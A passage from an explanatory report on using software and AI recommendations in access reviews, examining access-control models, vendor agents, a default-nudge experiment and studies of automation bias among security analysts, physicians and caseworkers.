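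Other measures can make a model look much better than it is. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) tested neural networks and older methods on the Amazon data, training them on 80% of the records and testing them on the rest. All the methods did well on the F1 score, which combines the share of granted requests that people had approved with the share of approved requests that the model granted. But a rule that grants every request would score about 0.97 out of 1 on this data while missing every denial. The neural networks leaned towards granting access, and they wrongly granted a large share of the requests that people had denied.

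The researchers blame the imbalance in the data and suggest giving denials more weight in training or raising the threshold for granting access. Either change should catch more denials but also refuse more requests that people had approved. On most of their artificial datasets, where grants and denials were more balanced, the networks granted fewer than 5% of the requests they should have refused.

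The Amazon data also show that a person's attributes may reveal little about what access they have. When the researchers plotted the records, approved and denied requests overlapped heavily, so people with very similar attributes had received different answers. In a second Amazon dataset, some people with identical attributes had different access, and none of the methods did well. The data may leave out what each person was working on, or some of the decisions may have been mistakes, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

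A more basic problem for access reviews is that the labels record whether somebody approved a request at the time, not whether the employee needed the access, let alone whether they still need it years later. A model that predicted every label correctly would reproduce the approvers' judgement, including their carelessness. Requests also differ from review items, because an employee who requests access usually has a current reason to want it. Maria's payment right would count as a correct approval in such data, since she needed it when she got it.

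In Groll and colleagues' test on the European campaign, experts judged whether the access was excessive. That came closer to the right question, but the test couldn't show how much excessive access the software missed.

### Language models

A language model can read material that the other methods don't use, such as a permission's description or the reason someone gave for requesting it. Kern suggested that such models might find errors in access data or give reviewers an overview, but knew of no researchers who had tried this.

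*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tests Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a related task, judging requests for data against written policies. The system, which refuses by default, checks the user, the sensitivity of the data, the business purpose and the applicable rules. It then approves the request, approves it with conditions or denies it, and gives its reasons. Experts rated the reasons highly, but the test covered only fourteen cases. Even a perfect result on so few cases would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly one in five.

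*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) used Gemini models and ChatGPT to infer an organisation's access rules from artificial records of who had access to what. The models produced coherent rules for small systems, but doing so for large ones remained unsolved. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes a language model that makes access decisions and explains them. No published study seems to have tested a language model's recommendations in an actual access review.

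Companies have moved ahead of the research. Microsoft released a preview of its Access Review Agent in September 2025. *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025) presented it as a way to guide reviewers through their decisions in a chat. Microsoft explains that a fixed scoring method, rather than the language model, produced the recommendations from seven signals, including inactivity, past decisions and whether the organisation had processed a job change for the person in the past 30 days. The language model then turned the signals into a readable justification and answered the reviewer's questions.

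This division of labour makes the recommendation itself repeatable, but a well-written justification can't correct a bad signal. For instance, if transfers were spread evenly over the year, the 30-day window would miss about two-thirds of those between quarterly reviews. Microsoft's agent could also give a different recommendation from the company's ordinary review page, leaving the manager to choose between them.

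The agent could handle at most 35 decisions per review, while the European campaign had 71,464. Microsoft withdrew the preview in March 2026 after customer feedback, without making the agent generally available. It said it would apply what it had learned to its main review product.

Okta gives its language model a larger role in judging access. Its Security Access Review lets administrators examine a person's access, for example after a security incident. According to Okta's *Identity Governance* (2025), a model supplied by Anthropic receives data on who has access and how they got it, then summarises the access and whether it should continue.

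Okta warns that the summaries may rate access as more or less risky than it is, especially when a person has complicated entitlements or many applications. The summaries are therefore least dependable for the people whose access is hardest to review by hand. Okta tests the system with another language model and, where needed, human evaluators. It doesn't publish the results, saying attackers could exploit them.

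A more capable model may make fewer of these mistakes, but it still depends on what the organisation has recorded. If the personnel database still lists Maria in accounts payable, the records support recommending that she keep her payment right, however good the model is.

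## What preselected answers did to reviewers' decisions

Only one published experiment seems to have tested what reviewers do with recommendations in an access review. Baumer and colleagues studied the simplest kind of recommendation, a preselected answer, or default.

### What the specialists expected

The researchers chose defaults partly because studies of other decisions rank them among the most effective nudges. The ten specialists they interviewed rated defaults and other changes to a review on a scale of −2 to +2. They gave defaults +2 for coping with scale and with frequent reviews, but −2 for lack of knowledge and for human error. No other change received a −2.

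Seven specialists expected preselected answers to save work, though two pointed out that the number of decisions would stay the same. Eight expected reviewers to take less care, and seven worried that reviewers would rely on recommendations that are sometimes wrong. Four doubted that preselected answers would satisfy the compliance rules. Three questioned whether leaving a preselected answer in place counts as a decision.

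### An invented marketing department

The participants were 102 students in Germany, mostly studying business informatics or IT security, who didn't know the study was about nudges. They worked remotely in a commercial review tool, and each played the busy head of a marketing department. The only reward was a raffle for one €100 gift card.

A one-page case document told them to follow the principle of least privilege. It warned that any excessive permission was a security threat, but that employees who lost a permission they needed might be unable to work until they regained it through a slow request. It then described the jobs of the graphic design, social media and event management teams, their leaders, a secretary and a trainee.

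The document didn't list the right answers, so participants had to work them out. For example, team leads set their staff's bonuses, while the secretary reads the amounts from the personnel system and arranges the payments. A careful reader could infer that the secretary needs to see the bonuses but not change them.

Everyone reviewed the same 160 entitlements, of which 80 were justified and 80 excessive. The researchers randomly assigned 34 people to each of three groups. Every line had an "approve" and a "remove" button. Neither was preselected for the first group, "approve" was preselected for the second, and "remove" was preselected for the third. Participants could change any answer.

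The software recorded all 16,320 decisions and the time each person took. The researchers capped the times at 60 minutes because some participants had taken a break. Afterwards, participants answered four questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from −3 to +3.

### Faster reviews of similar quality

Of the 102 participants, 99 improved the department's access, lowering the false discovery rate and raising balanced accuracy. The table shows the average for each group.

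| | Before the review | No default | All "keep" | All "remove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | – | 26 | 19 | 21 |
| Entitlements removed (80 would be right) | – | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.2% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| False discovery rate | 50.0% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| False omission rate | 0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Mental demand | – | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
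| Time pressure | – | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Own performance | – | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Frustration | – | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The number of removals differed significantly between the groups (*p* = .039). Differences this large would arise only about 4% of the time if defaults had no effect. Mental demand (*p* = .049) and frustration (*p* = .038) also differed. In pairwise comparisons on these two measures, only the "remove" group differed significantly from the group without a default. Balanced accuracy and the two error rates did not differ significantly.

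None of these findings is very firm. All three *p*-values are just below the usual .05 threshold, and the researchers tested at least six measures, so one or more of the differences could be luck. A strict correction for multiple tests would leave none of them significant. The groups of 34 are also too small to rule out an effect on quality. The researchers calculated that the study had a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 13% chance of detecting a small one.

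The "keep" group took about a quarter less time than the group without a default, a difference of seven minutes. Part of the difference came from pressing fewer buttons, because its members left about 94 of the 160 answers unchanged. They probably also spent less time thinking, since the difference is more than four seconds for each unchanged answer, but their decisions were no worse.

Across all participants, time spent did not correlate significantly with decision quality. The average participant spent about eight seconds on each entitlement, less than the ten seconds that some commentators treat as a sign of rubber-stamping, but most decisions were right. Real managers may need longer, since they don't have a one-page guide to everyone's job.

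The six fastest participants were an exception. They finished within six minutes, or about two seconds per item, and their balanced accuracy averaged 77.1%. They would have scored 87.2% by keeping everything, so at least some of them must have removed a lot of access that people needed.

### Counting the mistakes

Balanced accuracy makes the reviews look better than they were because it also counts 232 permissions that nobody held or should have held, which no participant could get wrong. The number of mistakes in the 160 actual decisions is more informative and can be calculated from the published averages.

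Let *c* be the number of excessive entitlements that a participant removed and *w* the number of justified ones. Then:

- removals = *c* + *w*
- balanced accuracy = ½ × [(80 − *w*) ÷ 80 + (232 + *c*) ÷ 312]

The 312 are all the permissions that people shouldn't have, made up of the 80 excessive entitlements and the 232 that nobody held. For the group without a default, removals were 67.5 and balanced accuracy was 0.919, which gives *c* ≈ 59.7 and *w* ≈ 7.8. The same calculation works for the other groups:

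| | Excessive entitlements removed | Justified entitlements removed |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 75% (60 of 80) | 10% (8 of 80) |
| All "keep" | 74% (59 of 80) | 9% (7 of 80) |
| All "remove" | 80% (64 of 80) | 16% (13 of 80) |

Without a default, participants kept 57.8% of the entitlements, although only half were justified. They kept about 20 excessive entitlements and removed only 8 justified ones. Baumer and colleagues suggest that status quo bias could explain both this imbalance and the small effect of the "keep" default, which encouraged what participants already tended to do.

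The "remove" group kept 51.8%, almost exactly the right share. Compared with the group without a default, its members removed about five more excessive entitlements but also about five more justified ones, so the result does not reflect better judgment.

The paper's averages contradict its statement that the "remove" group revoked fewer excessive entitlements than the group without a default. If the "remove" group had revoked fewer than 60 excessive entitlements, more than 17 of its 77 removals would have been wrong, and its false omission rate would have been well above the published 3.9%. The mistake probably comes from reading the higher false discovery rate as a lower catch rate. But the false discovery rate can also rise because reviewers remove justified access, even if they catch more of the excess.

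### When the default was wrong

Each uniform default was right for half of the entitlements and wrong for the other half, so its good and bad effects could cancel out in a group's average. To separate these effects, the researchers combined the "keep" group's decisions on justified entitlements with the "remove" group's decisions on excessive ones. Every default in this set was correct. The remaining decisions formed a second set, in which every default was wrong.

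| | Every default right | Every default wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 93.1% | 88.5% |
| False discovery rate | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| False omission rate | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Excessive entitlements removed | 80% | 74% |
| Justified entitlements removed | 9% | 16% |

The last two rows again follow from the published averages. Wrong defaults lowered the catch rate from about 80% to 74% and raised wrongful removals from about 9% to 16% of the justified entitlements. This is the closest thing to a measurement of automation bias in access reviews, specifically of errors of commission. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission because every item had a default in the groups that received them.

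Preselected answers had a small effect. Participants answered about 14% of items incorrectly when the default was right, 17.5% when there was no default and 21% when the default was wrong. They corrected about 79 of every 100 wrong defaults and left 21 in place. Without a default, they would have made 17 or 18 mistakes on the same items, so the wrong defaults added only three or four mistakes per hundred.

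Good defaults helped about as little. Even when every preselected answer was correct, participants left a fifth of the excessive access in place, although they could have avoided all mistakes by accepting those answers.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the "remove" default. Compared with no default, it raised the removal of both excessive and justified entitlements by about six percentage points each. The "keep" default changed each by about one point. The "remove" default seems to have made participants somewhat more willing to remove access in general, without making them better or worse at telling which access to remove.

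Baumer and colleagues didn't report a significance test for the rearranged decisions. The false omission rate, which rises with wrongful removals, didn't differ significantly between the original groups, so chance may account for some of the effect.

### Two people who accepted everything

One participant in the "keep" group kept all 160 entitlements, and one in the "remove" group removed all 160. The specialists had feared this behavior, but only these two of the 68 people who saw defaults showed it. In a conference talk about the study, Baumer and colleagues concluded that reviewers "did not blindly follow the nudge".

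These two reviewers had a large influence on the averages. Without them, the difference in catch rate between right and wrong defaults would shrink from about six percentage points to four, and the difference in wrongful removals from about seven points to five.

The researchers still had reason to include them, because in a real campaign a manager who submits an untouched list does more damage than one who occasionally accepts a wrong suggestion. But an experiment of this size can't show how common such managers are. If the true share were 10%, a sample of 68 would still contain two or fewer about 3% of the time. Students who volunteer for a study may also be more conscientious than managers with a compliance deadline. The two might have rushed even without a default, although nobody in the group without one gave the same answer to every item.

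The specialists would have had more reason to worry if people relied on defaults mainly when they were unsure. To check for this, the researchers estimated how hard each entitlement was from the mistakes of the group without a default. They found no significant link between difficulty and the effect of the default. But only 34 people in each group judged each entitlement, so these estimates were rough and the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link.

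Participants judged their own work fairly accurately with or without defaults. In all three groups, self-ratings correlated at about 0.6 with balanced accuracy. The groups with defaults rated themselves slightly higher on average than the group without them, though they were no more accurate overall.

### Why real recommendations may have more influence

The students had little reason to believe the defaults. Anyone who saw "remove" selected on every line, including for the email program the whole department uses, could tell that the software had not assessed each entitlement. The screen showed no risk score, no explanation and no claim that an algorithm had examined anything. The specialists were worried about reviewers who trust the software, so the experiment did not test their concern.

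Real products can preselect answers item by item. *Making Access Decisions*, a help page on a US Department of Justice website, describes an option that automatically marks an item as approved if the software recommends approval. A manager who sees 50 items already approved and ten left open may reasonably assume that the software separated them for a reason.

Research on data labelling indicates that suggestions tailored to each item can strongly influence people's decisions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people sorted material into categories with or without help from a language model. All five people labelling an item agreed in 8% of cases without help, but in 38% when the model's suggested labels were already highlighted. The increase shows that people followed the suggestions, but it does not show that they made more mistakes, because the categories were a matter of judgement.

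*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking tables of emissions data that AI had already filled in, a task with right and wrong answers. People with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, although more than half of the participants did not answer the survey about their attitudes. The accuracy of the first three tables made no difference to how people handled the next seven. If managers behave the same way, a few obviously bad recommendations at the top of a list won't make them check the rest more carefully.

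The students' situation also differed from a manager's in ways that could make managers more or less likely than the students to follow the software's suggestions. The students had all the information they needed on one page, while a manager who doesn't know what "FIN_AP_07" means may have only the software's suggestion to rely on. But managers also know things about their staff that no case document contains, so they may easily spot a wrong suggestion about a close colleague. The students faced no consequences for a mistake, whereas a manager might follow a recommendation to have an excuse if something goes wrong.

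Two of the four researchers, Baumer and Kern, worked for Nexis, whose review tool the experiment used. The emphasis on saved time and lower stress therefore calls for some caution, since both are selling points for such a feature. The affiliation matters less for the main result, because a company gains little from reporting that defaults don't improve the quality of decisions. The researchers published their data and analysis code, so others can check the figures.

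### The same mistakes at a realistic base rate

Half of the entitlements in the experiment were excessive, more than twice the 22.8% that the specialists estimated for real organisations. When a smaller share is excessive, reviewers have more justified access that they could remove by mistake. The table applies each group's approximate error rates to 1,000 entitlements, of which 228 are excessive and 772 justified.

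| | No default | All "keep" | All "remove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive entitlements removed | 171 | 169 | 182 |
| Justified entitlements removed | 77 | 69 | 124 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 31% | 29% | 40% |

Even without a default, about three in ten removals would be wrong, compared with little more than one in ten in the experiment. A second check on every rejection, like GitLab's, would catch some of these mistakes before anyone lost access.

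The "remove" default looks much worse at this base rate. Compared with no default, it would lead reviewers to remove 11 more excessive entitlements but also 47 more justified ones, or about four extra wrongful removals for each extra correct one. Baumer and colleagues consider some extra wrongful removals tolerable, because approving excessive access makes it look legitimate and creates a false sense of security. But at this ratio, leaving aside the time saved, the default would be worthwhile only if a wrongful approval cost the organisation at least four times as much as a wrongful removal. In the earlier cost example, the two cost the same.

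Real managers almost certainly don't make mistakes at these rates. A reviewer who wrongly removed 10% of justified access would remove 10% of the list even if none of it was excessive. The reviewers in the European campaign removed only 1.2%, so they must have been far more reluctant to remove access than the students were.

It is hard to say how a "remove" default would affect such reluctant reviewers. They have more room for improvement than the students, who already caught three-quarters of the excess. But they might waste time changing nearly every answer back to "keep".

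### The search for a second study

Baumer and colleagues invited others to repeat the experiment with more participants or with "smart defaults", which the software chooses separately for each item. They ended their talk by asking for more research on access reviews, which they called an understudied usability problem.

No replication seems to have appeared. Kern summarises the experiment in a dissertation published two years later but mentions no replication, and still lists the targeted use of nudges in access reviews as a topic for future work. Nexis' *Research*, a list of publications by the company's researchers that runs to 2026, includes no second user study of access reviews.

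The closest follow-up to the access review experiment studied the adoption of passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's devices. In *Moving Beyond Passwords*, Reittinger, Glas and Pernul (2026) tested several nudges towards passkeys on 3,680 users of a healthcare booking platform. Two of the three had worked on the access review experiment. In the default version, the software started creating a passkey straight away, and users had to cancel if they preferred a password. Where the researchers tested this version, it led to the highest adoption rates.

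The trial was much larger than the access review experiment, and its participants were real users making decisions about their own accounts. It confirms that defaults can change security behaviour outside the laboratory. But the researchers wanted every user to make the same choice, so the trial couldn't show whether people notice when a default is wrong.

Reittinger and colleagues also cite the earlier experiment as evidence that defaults can lead to "substantial behavior change" in access reviews, which is a generous description of its results. The "remove" default led to about ten more removals out of 160, half of them mistakes, and the "keep" default changed the number of removals by less than two.

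## Over-reliance on scores and explanations in other kinds of decision

Students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment saw preselected answers without scores or reasons, and the wrong answers had only a small effect. Review software often adds scores and reasons, but no published study seems to have measured how these change managers' decisions.

Evidence from related security work is also thin. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls research on how such signals affect security analysts' decisions "scant". The closest evidence comes from studies of people who check suspicious emails, diagnose patients or screen calls about children at risk.

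Researchers studied over-reliance long before today's AI. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Goddard and colleagues reviewed clinical software in 2012 and found that wrong advice led to errors, and that the way the software presented its advice and the effort people put into checking it both played a part.

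### Security analysts and false all-clears

Microsoft has an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it on 167 professional security analysts. Each judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious, with extra pay for speed and accuracy.

A control group of 52 analysts worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. For this second group, the emails marked malicious came first. Bono told these analysts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right, as were about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts.

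The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue by giving one harmless email the verdict "malicious" and one real threat the verdict "not malicious". This second verdict came with a reason that would suit a harmless email of the same kind.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts correct without the agent | Analysts correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", rightly | 82% | 88% |
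| "Malicious", wrongly | 52% | 46% |
| "Not malicious", rightly | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts missed 17% of the planted threats when they worked alone and 46% when they saw a false all-clear. A wrong "malicious" verdict hardly changed their answers. Analysts with the agent also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, so they seem to have investigated the alarms and accepted many of the all-clears without checking.

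The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts always reached the email it had wrongly cleared among their last 20, while the control group could reach it at any point. Another 59 analysts worked through the emails in the agent's order without seeing its verdicts. Their results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the published breakdown doesn't include them.

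Across the 20 emails marked "not malicious", the all-clears also prevented about four false alarms for the average analyst and added about 0.3 missed threats. That is one more missed threat for every 14 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed threat does.

Analysts caught 54% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared. Bono, who works for Microsoft, still concludes that they need not see the emails it clears, because they mostly agree with it. If the agent finds 80% of threats, analysts who see every email would catch about 81% of all threats, while those who see only the flagged emails would catch about 70%. Similarly, an organisation that leaves unflagged entitlements off its managers' lists gives them less to review, but they can't catch the risky access that the scoring missed.

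Microsoft also ran the trial that comes closest to access management. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave 162 freelance identity administrators four tasks involving the rules for when people may sign in. One task was to find new users whom the existing rules didn't cover, and 76% of the administrators who had the agent's suggestions succeeded, compared with 49% of those who didn't. Across all four tasks, the suggestions raised scores by 48% and cut the time needed for a given level of accuracy by 43%.

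These are large gains, but Bono and colleagues say they did not measure over-reliance. The trial also had no comparison with the agent working alone, so it is unclear whether the administrators added anything to its suggestions or just copied them.

### Doctors and planted errors

Medical researchers have tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

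Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed suggestions contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if those errors did not affect scores on the other three, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

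Every physician in the trial had AI advice, so the gap combines two effects. The flawed suggestions may have led some physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis. Others may have been wrong from the start and missed the help that the other group received. Separating the two effects requires knowing each physician's diagnosis before they saw the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. The physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

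Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and CORA was right, and gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. Average accuracy still rose because CORA seldom contradicted a correct answer.

Other studies have found much larger and much smaller effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

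Accuracy fell far less in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

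Experience helped in both studies that compared experienced and inexperienced readers. Training may similarly explain why, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. But cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

The total harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists clearly did worse by adopting its error in only 12. An organisation therefore needs to know its software's error rate as well as its managers' habits.

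### Risk scores in child protection

Child protection workers use risk scores much as a manager might in an access review. When someone reports a concern, software estimates the danger to the child, and a worker decides whether to investigate.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which only some workers saw the scores. Among children who had a high score of 20 but whom workers decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when workers had not seen the scores, compared with 0.1 when they had. The scores apparently helped workers choose which high-scoring cases they could safely leave alone.

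The researchers also estimated what would have happened if workers had deferred to the score slightly more often and investigated more of the high-scoring children. They found no significant benefit. The workers' judgement seems to have added something the score lacked.

An earlier study, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow the software when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they had the caller's account as well as the score. A manager who knows that Maria has changed departments also has information to check the score against.

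### Do people with advice beat the better of the two?

A manager who decides with the help of software recommendations does not necessarily do better than the manager or the software would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains.

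The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual results. In the breakdown given in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The same researchers updated the work two years later in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers made small checks.

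People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

The phishing trial shows how both can be true. Bono awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so a perfect score was 40. From the published percentages, the average scores work out as follows:

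| | Approximate points out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 29 |
| Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts | 33 |
| Agent's verdicts, accepted without question | 35 |

Analysts who used the agent corrected some of its mistakes, but they also overruled correct verdicts, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of the corrections. They relied on the agent too much for the planted threats and too little for most of the other emails.

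It is hard for a person and an AI together to beat the better of the two, partly because researchers find out which one was better only after the experiment. When the two are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher, and the combination is compared with that higher score. This makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

The older analysis is probably the better guide for access reviews because it covered mostly traditional software. The newer one left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many review products resemble. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so an average can't show whether a particular company's managers improve on its software, especially when the vendor doesn't publish how often the software is right.

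### When reasons mislead and when they help

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could make people more likely to accept AI advice even when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites this result as a warning against simply giving people more information. A likely cause of the effect is that an explanation makes the advice look carefully considered. People who read it may feel they have checked the advice when they have only checked that the explanation sounds plausible.

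Even a true reason may not justify the recommendation. If the software recommends keeping Maria's payment right because she used it last month, the manager can confirm from the log that she did, but not that she needed it for her current job.

In five studies with 731 participants in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Suppose the software recommends removing Maria's payment right because she moved to procurement in January. Her manager can confirm the move from memory. If the reason is instead that people with similar access rarely use the right, the manager would have to request data from several colleagues' accounts, and asking Maria what she does would be quicker.

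The earlier cost example shows how little time a manager may be willing to spend on a check. A wrongful approval costs the manager $5, and their time costs $1 a minute. At a base rate of 20%, checking an item is worth at most 60 seconds of the manager's time. If the hypothetical detector leaves 7.7% excessive access among its unflagged items, checking one of those is worth only 23 seconds to the manager, although it is worth about 15 minutes to the organisation. Useful advice therefore gives a manager less reason to check, and the manager has to be able to test an explanation within those 23 seconds.

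In a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The other groups received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

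| AI output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

The last two columns cover right diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's errors. This is true compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

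Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. Step-by-step reasoning kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy, but it had no significant advantage in cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. Each version made only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not always in the same cases, so the figures for following wrong advice are rough.

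The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. They followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when its step-by-step explanation contained an error.

Cited sources can be as persuasive as reasons. Physicians in CORA's trial rated whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When CORA contradicted a physician's correct initial answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

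Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, and the errors that came with apparently good sources may have been harder to spot. Trusting the sources was also sensible in general, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. The sources misled physicians in the minority of cases where they seemed to support a wrong answer. Okta's green checks could mislead a manager in the same way when they result from a careless earlier approval.

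According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues report a more favourable result in their 2026 analysis, in which people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But that result is about average performance, which can rise even if people follow wrong advice more often. It also comes from comparing different experiments, so something other than the explanations may account for the difference.

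### Showing how sure the software is

Another approach is to show people which recommendations to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

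The trial can't show whether the general figure or the individual ratings caused the difference. The phishing trial suggests that a general figure isn't enough, since analysts who knew that 95% of the all-clears were right couldn't tell which were wrong.

The ratings in Qazi and colleagues' trial came from three AI models of different families rather than from ChatGPT alone, so physicians were in effect seeing a second opinion. A confidence label in an access review may add much less. If the same software produces both the recommendation and the label from the same out-of-date personnel record, it can give a wrong recommendation a high confidence rating.

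### Answering before seeing the advice

People can also commit to an answer before the software shows its own. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods, known as cognitive forcing, in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, these methods reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

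Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when they saw the AI's explanation first.

But answering first doesn't always improve the final decision. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US clinicians use a specially instructed version of GPT-4, either before or after giving their own answers. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% if they answered first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance, but those who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

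The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than either group. In such a test, clinicians have more to gain from accepting advice than from resisting it. The result is weak evidence of how answering first would work with less reliable software.

Clinicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for those who saw the AI first. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Clinicians didn't seem to mind the extra step, and nearly all in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work.

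Clinicians in the experiment who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI was partly echoing the clinician. When a person answers first, the software's second opinion is therefore useful only if that answer is withheld from it.

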